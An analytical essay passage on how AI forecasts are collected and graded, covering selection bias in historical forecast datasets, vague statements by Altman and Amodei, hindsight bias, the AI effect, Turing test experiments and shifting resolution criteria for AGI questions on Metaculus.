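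Of eleven forecasts, jessicata rated only one "correct" without qualification, and it was also a forecast of limited change. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, had predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks on a list by the end of 2025.

Giving full credit to every forecast that nothing much will happen would overcorrect, because such forecasts are usually right. Someone who predicted every January from 1997 to 2016 that no program would beat a top Go player on even terms that year would have been right nineteen times out of twenty, or 95% of the time, without foreseeing AlphaGo's win in 2016. The State of AI Report (2026) deliberately omits such forecasts on the grounds that they would score well without telling readers anything. A better approach is to include them and compare every forecaster with a baseline, so that sceptics get credit only on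 questions where others expected something to happen.

Scepticism that turned out wrong also goes uncounted if nobody recorded it. *Futurism's Track Record* suggests, as an impression from wide reading in the history of technology, that educated opinion has almost always massively underestimated what would become feasible, while futurists judged feasibility much better but often expected things too soon. If so, the written record will make people look more over-optimistic than they were, because futurists left dates that anyone can check, while people who never took a technology seriously seldom wrote down a date by which it would not arrive.

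### Two attempts to recover the older record

In the most systematic search for old AI forecasts, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) found 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) converted each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecast gave a range. When a forecast dated only a partial AI or a superintelligence, the paper used that date unchanged.

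Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 forecasts as expert, and about a third of these (21) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. So did 13 of the 33 other forecasts. The 15 forecasts that had already failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern. They concluded that there was no sign that experts added anything on this question. They also rejected the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

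The fifteen failures are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem, because human-level AI did not exist in 2012 and every forecast that it would arrive by an earlier date had to be a miss. A 1970 forecast that it would take more than fifty years was doing well, but its date had not come, so the collection did not count it as a hit. In the formula, *b* was zero, so the apparent miss rate would have been 100% whatever the real one was.

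AI Impacts later checked the collection and reduced it from 95 entries to 65 in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed duplicates, survey results entered as if they were one person's forecast, repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years, and some entries that weren't about general AI. It also added a few that the original search had missed. The median date stayed at 2030, while the mean moved from 2040 to 2046.

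Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, overturned the finding about experts by pointing out that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each person arrived at a forecast, which had "expert authority" as one possible entry. Kurzweil and several others were counted as experts on one occasion and non-experts on another. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

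Armstrong then compared the groups again using AI Impacts' categories. Among researchers working specifically on general AI, 54% of forecasts fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. The data are sparse, but the groups no longer look alike. Every group except "everyone else" still favored dates a couple of decades away.

Cleaning the data could not add forecasts from people who had never published a date. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 remaining forecasts by origin and found that about 70% came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Most of those interviews had appeared on a website that MIRI created, and one of MIRI's founders belonged to the set of futurists. Searchers with friends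 in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts.

Muehlhauser had often heard that current AI forecasts were probably too optimistic because the field had a history of hype, so he read histories of AI and tracked down the original sources of famous predictions. He concluded that the early over-optimism was real but that later writers had exaggerated it. The over-optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, and some of it was extreme. In 1962, for example, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosive development in science by 1978. The best-known example of exaggeration is a 1970 article in *Life* magazine that quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article is unreliable (it gives Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald").

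Muehlhauser also found that the commercial excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. The MIRI collection has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. Anyone who counts the 1980s as a second round of failed predictions of human-level AI is probably scoring a forecast that few people made.

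The best check on the legend is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Asked when computers would show adult human intelligence, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later. All six public forecasts from before 1980 in AI Impacts' version of the collection gave it less than 30 years. Even if everyone who answered 20 to 50 years had meant less than 30, six randomly chosen respondents would all have given such dates only about 4% of the time. Part of the gap may be a real change of mind, since some of the six forecasts were written before the disappointments of the late 1960s, but selection probably explains much of it.

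Muehlhauser acknowledged that he never found Minsky's long written rebuttal to *Life*, or a chart on which the mathematician Ed Moore had placed computer scientists by how closely they thought computers resembled brains. He did not ask surviving pioneers what they had expected, and their memories might have been unreliable by then. He also tried to judge which early sceptics would have persuaded him at the time, but admitted that he could not read them without knowing what happened over the next fifty years.

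### Better ways to collect forecasts

Surveying a defined population deals with much of the problem, because people who expect nothing dramatic get the same question as everyone else, but it depends on them answering. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked about 550 people when machines would be able to do most human jobs, and 170 responded. The response rate was 65% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and 10% among members of the Greek association for AI. The conference-goers were about a fifth of those invited but gave 42% of the responses. Their median date was 2040, the earliest of the four groups surveyed and the same as the overall median.

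Respondents could also tick "never", and 28 did so when asked for the year by which they would be 90% sure. Müller and Bostrom reported the number but left these answers out of their averages. The published 90% date of 2075 therefore covers only respondents who gave a year, and including the others would have made it later.

Fixing the questions in advance prevents anyone from choosing them to suit the outcome, and it puts forecasts of no change on record. But someone still has to choose the questions. Epoch AI describes the AI Digest survey for 2025 as tracking something like the worldview of *AI 2027*, with about half its questions on benchmarks related to automating AI research. The follow-up, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, covers the developments that its organisers think matter most. Inviting people with other views to write some of the questions would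 help, but a survey would still miss developments that none of its question writers had imagined.

A published archive mainly protects against forgetting. The State of AI Report never edits a forecast after publishing it and prints a verdict on each one, which keeps the failures on record. But it chooses which forecasts to make and grades them itself. One reader of jessicata's list proposed a program that would gather and grade every testable prediction by the hundred or so most influential AI commentators, so that neither forecasters nor collectors could choose which ones to include. That would produce a much fairer record of what influential commentators say in public, though this still differs greatly from what the field believes.

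Forecasts that were kept can still be hard to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined past forecasting exercises that looked ten or more years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. The information needed to check a forecast was sometimes hard to find, and many of the forecasts were too imprecise to judge.

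## Vague wording and readings chosen after the outcome

Two of the four misses on AI Forecast Ledger each depend on how the grader reads one sentence. In January 2025, Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, wrote about AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) joining the workforce. Two months later, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, spoke about AI writing 90% of code. A grader who read both statements generously could count two more hits, raising the ledger's hit rate from 20% to 60% without any new evidence.

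### Two sentences from 2025

In *Reflections*, Altman (2025) wrote that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they may "materially change the output of companies". At a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025, transcribed as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that programming was not far from a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", which meant by 10 September at the latest. He also said that AI may be writing essentially all of the code within twelve months.

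Each statement has several plausible readings.

| Speaker | Reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | There is some chance that agents will do useful work in 2025 | Cannot fail |
| Altman | Agents change what some companies produce | Hit, because of programming agents |
| Altman | Agents do employees' work in many kinds of job | Miss |
| Altman | Agents cause a jump in national productivity | Miss |
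| Amodei | AI writes 90% of the lines at Anthropic and some other firms | Hit, by his own account |
| Amodei | AI writes 90% of all new code | Miss |
| Amodei | Companies need 90% fewer programmers | Miss, but he never said this |

Graders have disagreed about Altman's sentence. Newport (2026), in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, took it to mean digital employees that a manager could assign projects to, and judged that they had not arrived. He granted that agents were impressive at programming, but found nothing comparable for other work. In one example, an OpenAI agent spent fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), on an anonymous blog, gave partial credit because some companies were using agents, though their output had not changed materially at scale. The ledger's compilers recorded a miss.

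One person fixed a reading of Altman's claim in advance, in a question on a small play-money market titled *Is Sam Altman right that we will see AI agents materially change*. The question would resolve as yes if news outlets reported mass layoffs of knowledge workers due to AI, or if a broad measure of US business productivity grew by more than 5% in the year. The market probability was 10%. Setting the criteria beforehand was good practice, but these are far more demanding than Altman's words, since agents could have transformed hundreds of companies without either criterion being met.

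The word "may" in Altman's forecast matters most for a score. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) opened by reporting that agents "will" join the workforce, although it quoted his original wording further down. If Altman meant a 30% chance and the event didn't happen, his Brier score would be 0.09, but a grader who took "will" as certainty would give him 1.00. Altman had just written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, so readers had some reason to think he meant more than a bare possibility. But he gave no probability, so the sentence can't be scored as written.

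Amodei's forecast is much better, since it gives a number and a deadline and doesn't qualify the 90% with "may", but it doesn't specify whose code he meant. In an early 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that the forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He also called the share of lines a very weak criterion and complained that people had read his forecast as a prediction that 90% of software engineers would become unnecessary.

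The transcript supports him about the engineers. He had said that programmers would still decide what to build, how it should fit with other people's code and whether the design was secure. It gives less support to "some places", because he was answering a question about jobs in general, said "the code" without qualification, and went on to predict that the same would happen in every industry. The best evidence for the narrower reading is that he introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic's own experience. Most listeners would probably have understood him to mean code in general, and on that reading his forecast was wrong. Fortune (2025) read it that way, writing "all the code produced" three days later.

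The following January, Fortune (2026) judged the forecast largely true at Anthropic, but restated it as "up to 90%" within "six to nine months". The later deadline gives Amodei three extra months, and "up to 90%" is true of any share from zero to 90%. Even a grader with access to one company's records would have to decide whether AI "wrote" a line that a programmer then corrected. Patel pointed out that, in one sense, compilers already write all the lines of software, because they translate programmers' code into machine instructions.

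### Remembering a forecast after the outcome

Graders may not notice that they are picking a convenient reading. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable or better predicted than it was.

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, studied how students in Israel remembered their forecasts about President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before a visit, the students gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Between two weeks and several months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to repeat their numbers, or to reconstruct them if they had forgotten. The students then said which events they thought had happened.

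About three-quarters of them tended to remember higher probabilities than they had really given to events that they believed had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. The effect was weaker for events that they believed had not happened, where only 57% tended to remember lower probabilities. For the events believed to have happened, Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical answers, in percentage points:

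$$\text{remembered} = 54 + 0.37 \times \text{original}$$

A forecast of 50% would therefore be remembered as about 72%. If the event happened, faulty memory alone would improve the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.08.

In related experiments, Fischhoff gave people a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. People told that a particular ending had happened gave it a probability 10.8 points higher, on average, than people not told an ending. He told another group an ending but asked them to answer as if they had not known it, and their answers were still 9.2 points too high.

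Newer experiments have mostly had similar results. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports average estimates of 61% with hindsight and 50% without. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants also remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but they rated the outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them. Memory distortion seems to be the more dependable part of the bias.

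Writing a forecast down preserves its number, but readers can still reinterpret a vague phrase later. These experiments didn't test how people interpret loosely worded predictions, though knowing the outcome probably influences that too. Readers today know that agents in 2025 were good at programming and poor at most office work, and they can easily interpret Altman's phrase "join the workforce" to fit either fact.

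### Nearly right, or right but early

Forecasters also have reputations to protect. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists in world politics for predictions in the late 1980s and the 1990s, then went back to them once the outcomes were known. He asked, for example, whether the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years and whether white minority rule in South Africa would last. Experts who had been at least 80% confident were right only 45% of the time.

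Tetlock sorted the mistaken experts' explanations into five defences. Some experts argued that the conditions for their prediction had never really held. Others blamed an outside event that no theory of politics could have covered. A third defence was that the predicted outcome had nearly happened. For example, experts who had expected a harsher Soviet regime tended to claim that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had almost succeeded. A fourth was that the outcome would still happen, only later than forecast. The fifth was that politics is so unpredictable that one failed forecast should not count against the thinking behind it.

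Tetlock acknowledged that any of these defences can be true, and the 1991 coup might really have succeeded. But the experts who had been most confident beforehand were the most likely to use them. Mistaken experts who relied heavily on the defences tended to stay as confident as before, while those who didn't use them tended to become less confident. If the defences had mainly been honest analysis, it would be odd for the experts with the most to explain away to find so many that applied.

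A forecast with a deadline is partly a forecast about the date, so it should count as a miss if the event happens late. Such misses are easy to defend as "right but early", because AI capabilities rarely go backwards and a forecast that some system will do something often comes true eventually. The State of AI Report (2026) attributes its own misses more to timing than to direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China within a year. Chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022, but the report had already recorded a miss and rightly did not change it.

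### Who does the grading

In a 1999 book, the futurist Ray Kurzweil made detailed predictions for 2009 and 2019. In 2010 he scored 147 of the 2009 predictions himself. He counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct (off by a year or two), 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. He combined the first two groups to report a success rate of 86%.

Stuart Armstrong, who had also analysed the old forecasts of human-level AI, divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers online to grade them in random order. Nine volunteers made 531 judgements on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Their judgements split about evenly between right and wrong. For 2019, Armstrong used 105 statements, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements. More than half of those were an outright "false".

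The graders in the 2019 exercise agreed moderately well. With the five answers numbered from 1 to 5, the standard deviation among graders of the same statement averaged 0.97. It would be 0 if they all agreed and 2 if half said "true" and half "false". They were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they called false. Disagreement of about one step on the scale could easily turn "weakly true" into "cannot decide", but it is unlikely to explain a gap between 86% and about half. Part of that gap may come from the way the text was divided, because splitting a compound prediction exposes the parts that failed. Kurzweil's credit for predictions that narrowly missed their dates accounts for only eight percentage points. Much of the rest probably came from his generous reading of his own wording.

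People who grade their own forecasts can also be hard on themselves, as Lifland and Kokotajlo were when they marked part of their AI 2027 scenario as behind pace after revising their own estimate of where it had started. The State of AI Report is neither especially harsh nor especially lenient. For the latest year, it graded its ten forecasts as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The success rate is 20% if only full hits count, 45% if partial hits get half credit, and 70% if they get full credit. The year before, with five hits, two partial hits and three misses, the rate was 50% counting only full hits and 60% with half credit. The rate therefore fell by 30 points under the first rule and 15 under the second.

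The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives reasons for each verdict, so readers can check the grades. In 2021 the report predicted that small image-recognition models would match the best accuracy of the time, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model it cited a year later reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters. The report graded the prediction a hit, although the model missed both thresholds and the report defines a partial hit as one where a threshold "was approached but not crossed". It also gave a partial hit to a prediction about an election-year investigation with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time", which is Tetlock's fourth defence almost word for word. It made nearly the same comment about a prediction that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a model, but graded that one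 a miss.

The authors have a policy of not editing published forecasts, but according to their scorecard, the 2024 report broadened a prediction about buying a chip company to "acquires or builds" and then counted it as a hit. Changing three doubtful hits to partial hits would lower the overall strict rate only from 48% to 43%. Outsiders can work this out only because the authors publish the reasons for their scores.

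An outside grader has no reputation at stake in the forecast but can still pick a convenient reading. In 2026, the ledger's compilers added Geoffrey Hinton's remark about radiologists. They decided that it would count as correct only if AI had displaced radiologists, and recorded a miss because the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Blind checks by two AI models gave the same verdict. This is good evidence about the number of radiologists, but it doesn't settle whether Hinton was talking about jobs at all.

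### When a summary changes the forecast

A forecast can also change meaning when it is reported. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked its members about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. A reader pointed out that the experts had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as closest to reality.

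A scenario can be the closest of three without having happened. The "rapid" scenario included AI that writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks, and a panel member might choose it in 2030 because the other two were further from what happened. A scenario's expected share of the votes also differs from its probability of winning the vote. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and that most will choose "moderate". Another sees a 20% chance of progress so dramatic that 95% of the panel chooses "rapid", and expects 5% to choose it otherwise. The second expert's expected share is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 5% = 23%. Both experts give the same answer, but the first thinks "rapid" has no chance of winning the vote and the second gives it a 20% chance.

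The institute accepted the criticism and rewrote its summary in late 2025, well before anyone could score the answers. If nobody had objected, someone in 2030 might have calculated Brier scores from probabilities the experts never gave.

### Strictness and plain speaking

Strict grading can seem unfair to people who speak plainly. Amodei gave a number and a date, which made his forecast more useful than Altman's but also made it possible to show that he was wrong. If graders penalize him but not forecasters who say only that something "may" happen, company heads will learn to hedge.

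The objection is a good reason not to reward vague forecasts, but it does little to justify reading clear ones loosely. Graders can deny credit to statements that could not have failed, and they can publish how far off a forecast was as well as whether it missed. They should also read the words as an ordinary listener would have at the time, even if a harsher reading is possible. People who forecast plainly lose little under these rules. If Amodei had meant only Anthropic and similar companies in March 2025, he could have said so in a few more words.

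It is best to choose a reading before the outcome is known, ideally by asking the forecaster soon after the statement. That is no longer possible for old forecasts, and Fischhoff's results suggest that telling graders to ignore the outcome would remove little of the hindsight bias. Instead, people who don't know the outcome could choose the reading, and others could then check it against the evidence. This won't work for famous events such as AlphaGo's victory, where the only honest option may be to publish a verdict for each plausible reading.

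Using several graders also helps, provided they can't see one another's verdicts or, where possible, the forecaster's name. Publishing their disagreements shows which verdicts depend on who did the grading. Neither step corrects a bias that all the graders share, and they usually share the bias that comes from knowing the outcome.

Some forecasts will remain too vague, and graders need an "unscorable" category for them. With *h* hits, *m* misses and *u* unscorable forecasts, the hit rate under the harshest and kindest readings runs from

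$$\frac{h}{h+m+u} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{h+u}{h+m+u}$$

Suppose a grader has 100 forecasts, with 30 hits, 30 misses and 40 unscorable. Excluding the unscorable forecasts gives a hit rate of 50%, but the rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on how many of the 40 are counted as hits. The grader should publish the unscorable forecasts themselves along with their number, because a grader could otherwise hide embarrassing misses among them.

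## Criteria that change once a machine meets them

People can change their minds about whether a milestone mattered even when the forecast was clearly worded. Everyone may agree that a machine has done what the forecaster described, and some may then decide that doing it was never a sign of intelligence. Researchers call this tendency the AI effect.

People in the field have complained for half a century that once a machine can do something, others stop counting it as intelligence. In her history *Machines Who Think* (1979), Pamela McCorduck described critics who met each new success by saying that it was not thinking. The same year, Douglas Hofstadter wrote in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that once somebody programs a mental ability, people soon stop seeing it as essential to real thinking. He credited the idea to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, quoting him as saying "AI is whatever hasn't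 been done yet." Tesler later said that he had actually called intelligence whatever machines haven't done yet. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told *Wired* in March 2002 that whenever researchers figure out a piece of AI, people call it just a computation. According to Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025), the AI pioneer John McCarthy complained in the 1970s that no one calls it AI any more once it works.

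The AI effect changes a forecast's score when a grader acts on it. Suppose someone gave an 80% chance that a machine would reach a milestone by a certain date, and it did. The forecast's Brier score is 0.04. If the grader then decides that the machine's method disqualifies it and changes the outcome from 1 to 0, the score worsens to 0.64, while the score for a 20% forecast improves from 0.64 to 0.04. If the grader disqualified every success this way, the forecaster who gave the lowest probability would always score best.

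### Turing's prediction and the 2025 experiment

In a 1950 paper, Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the person. Turing predicted that by about 2000 computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. He also thought that by then people could speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

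Turing was much more cautious about a harder version of his test, with no questions barred. In a 1952 BBC discussion, the mathematician Max Newman suggested it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance at this version, and Turing answered that it would take at least a hundred years.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) used the five-minute format with 126 psychology students and 158 online workers, and analysed 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system in two windows, then judged which was human. Jones and Bergen preregistered their main hypothesis, that interrogators would do no better than chance. This means the machine would win about half the time, which is a stricter standard than Turing's 30%.

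Some of the systems got only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also got a persona, an introverted 19-year-old who liked internet culture, used slang and mostly replied in fewer than five words.

| System | Share of games in which interrogators chose it as the human | At least 30% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | Yes | Yes |
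| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | Yes | Yes |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | Yes | No |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | No | No |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | No | No |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human significantly more often than they picked the real people. The results suggest that Turing set a low bar. The online workers judged ELIZA human in 27% of its games, three points short of Turing's 30%. Some chose it because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

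Turing's fifty-year forecast was wrong, but it is hard to say by how much. In June 2014, the organisers of a contest at the Royal Society in London announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had fooled 33% of the judges in five-minute conversations. That would meet Turing's figure and make his forecast about 14 years too early, but few researchers accepted the result. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used an easier version, in which the interrogator talks to only one partner, and found that people judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real humans 67% of the time. A grader who requires three parties and a 50% win rate would date the first pass to 2025.

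The writer Deni Ellis Béchard said the 2025 Turing test result "barely made the news", in an article that Semafor summarised. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, responded that challenges like the Turing test began as thought experiments when such tasks seemed impossible. lennxa quotes the passage in *On Jagged AGI*. Jones and Bergen concluded that the test measures how humanlike a system is, and measures intelligence only indirectly. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. A lack of knowledge was one of the better signs that a witness was human.

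In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current systems have general intelligence and that Turing would have agreed. They criticise sceptics who revise their hypotheses after every success so that they always predict failure just beyond it. A reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that their argument shifts from general intelligence to the term "artificial general intelligence".

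### Moved goalposts and poor proxies

Someone who says, after a machine passes a test, that the test never measured intelligence may be defending a conclusion they already held, or may have learned something about the test.

Chess is a good example of a criterion that changed because people learned something when a machine met it. *Toward Better AI Milestones* explains that researchers chose chess partly because it seemed to require reasoning and was easy to score. In 1979 Hofstadter predicted that no program that could only play chess would be able to beat everyone at it. He expected a program that could beat everyone to have general intelligence, and perhaps to get bored with chess. In February 1996, after Deep Blue had taken a game from Garry Kasparov, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. His forecast was wrong, but his new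 opinion was right, because Deep Blue's brute-force search was no use for anything but chess.

People can deny that a test required intelligence in order to protect a conclusion. *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a recurring cycle in which somebody proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, a program passes it, and people see how the program works and decide that the test can't have required intelligence. This reasoning is bad because it would disqualify any machine that people understood, however capable.

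To tell the cases apart, it helps to ask whether the critic described the test's weakness before a machine passed it, and whether the critic has now named another criterion that machines have not yet met.

In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1993), Shieber argued that the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots, had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. Because he had already objected to the contest, nobody could fairly accuse him of moving the goalposts if he dismissed a later winner. Jones and Bergen also published evidence before their 2025 result, reporting in 2024 that style and social behaviour mattered more in the Turing test than traditional notions of intelligence.

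The objection has to come from the same critic, though. Jones and Bergen cite a count of more than 800 separate claims and counterarguments about the Turing test, so somebody will have anticipated almost any complaint.

Critics who think a five-minute test with untrained judges is too easy can use the stricter criteria in Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). It requires at least two hours of conversation, with experts on AI as both judges and human participants. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of those participants. The question was still open in October 2025, with an estimated pass date of May 2029.

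*Hurtling through 2026* checks a list of such milestones. The AI systems that reached Olympiad gold in 2025 had failed the hardest problem, so one milestone was to solve the hardest one in 2026. Several systems got a perfect score that July. Another was to turn a one-paragraph prompt into a text adventure with ten hours of play, as good as a game the writer admired. The paper judges that one "pretty clearly not met yet".

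Failing these checks doesn't prove bad faith. Hofstadter recorded no doubts about chess before programs became good at it, but he admitted he had been wrong, and a critic who admits an error doesn't need to change the old verdict.

Some criteria become harder to meet even though nobody changes them. *Toward Better AI Milestones* considers measuring AI by the share of open requests for changes to public software that it could complete. As AI improves, it completes the easy requests and leaves the ones it can't do, so the share would stay near zero however good the systems became. Measuring the share of completed requests that AI handled avoids this problem, but it shows the combined effect of all the tools in use and can't be used to test a new one.

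### Bars that move down

Lowering the bar for success can make an optimistic forecast look correct. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus accused DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg of moving the goalposts this way. Legg had written that AGI was not far off, defining it as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Marcus said this subtly redefined the term from how the two had discussed it the year before, though he credited Legg with being clear.

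Legg has since distinguished between levels of AGI. "Minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while "full AGI" is also capable of exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. His forecasts for the two are therefore several years apart, though they reflect the same view of the technology. Each can be scored fairly against its own definition. But Legg had also given dates around 2028 for "human level AGI" as early as 2011, and a grader who used minimal AGI to resolve that older forecast would be choosing its meaning after the fact.

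Other definitions of AGI set different thresholds. OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. When the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that the model Claude Opus 4.5 met this definition, Ajeya Cotra disagreed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence and called for clearer milestones. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* discusses a definition with levels. The paper that proposed it rated current systems as "emerging" but not yet "competent" AGI. *A Definition of AGI* scores systems on ten kinds of mental ability against the standard of a well-educated adult, and gives GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, by two of the people behind that definition, argues that vague terms make AGI forecasts hard to compare. A fixed scale would help with new forecasts, but not with working out what earlier forecasters meant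 by AGI.

### Two Metaculus questions

Written resolution criteria should prevent most of this. Two of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus show how they can go wrong too.

The Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) opened in January 2020. Its original title and text referred to artificial general intelligence, and its web address still does, but the title now uses the more modest term "weakly general AI". Anyone who quotes an early forecast from this question as a date for AGI is using a name the question has since dropped.

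Under the rules on Metaculus, a single system has to meet four conditions:

- It must reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize.
- It must score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
- It must match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
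- It must learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes a format in which four judges each questioned a chatbot and a person for 25 minutes, and the chatbot had to fool half the judges. The contest last ran in 2019, without judges, and no longer exists, so when the question opened, its Loebner condition was already out of date. A separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), resolved as ambiguous.

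The SAT condition, which is about school mathematics, might also exclude a system with a perfect Olympiad score, because the system's training data probably contains more than ten SAT exams. Even a system that qualified might be unable to show it, because AI companies rarely publish their training data.

People disagree about how much remains. Blockchain News reports that in February 2026 Mollick counted every condition as met except the Atari game. But he credited more than one model, while the rules require a single system to meet every condition. If there is a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice will decide by majority vote. Manifold's play-money question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* relied instead on agreement among industry experts. One commenter objected that experts are biased and asked for a testable definition. Relying on expert opinion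 would also make the scoring subject to the AI effect again.

Metaculus' *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised* sets harder conditions. The system has to pass a two-hour Turing test with difficult questions, in which people can also send images and audio, assemble a detailed model Ferrari when connected to suitable robotic hardware, and do well on tests of academic knowledge and programming. *Forecasting AGI* quotes an earlier version of the knowledge condition that required at least 75% in every subject as well as a 90% average, while the version on the page in February 2026 required only the average. A system that averaged 92% but got 70% in one subject would fail under the old wording but pass under the new one. Early forecasters would then be scored on an easier event than the one they had considered.

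Both questions were still open in October 2026, when Metaculus showed median dates of September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI. A year earlier, the medians had been October 2027 and June 2033. The date for general AI had moved about two and a half years earlier, and the date for weakly general AI six weeks earlier. Perhaps many people forecasting weakly general AI are now mostly guessing when someone will choose to run the tests.

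### The question that OpenAI made void

A question can also lose its criterion because a company changes its rules. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, OpenAI originally rated its models' ability to persuade people on a scale from low to critical. AI Digest's 2025 survey asked whether the rating would rise from medium to high that year, and the median forecast was 40%. OpenAI removed the category that April, and the organisers resolved the question as not applicable, as Epoch AI reports.

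The scorers could instead have read the question literally and resolved it as no, because the rating never rose to high. The forecast would then have had a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.36 for a yes. Voiding the question is fairer to people who assumed that the category would survive, but it discards the forecasts of anyone who had allowed for its removal. It could also bias a larger record if companies tended to drop categories when an embarrassing rating was near, though there is no evidence that OpenAI did so here. A question about an outside measurement of persuasion would have avoided the problem, if anyone had been making one regularly.

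### Scoring the words and the meaning

The usual remedy is to score a forecast by its criterion as written and report separately whether the criterion measured what people cared about. A scorer would count a forecast that AI would pass a five-minute Turing test by 2025 as correct, and note separately that the test measured how humanlike a system seemed in a short chat.

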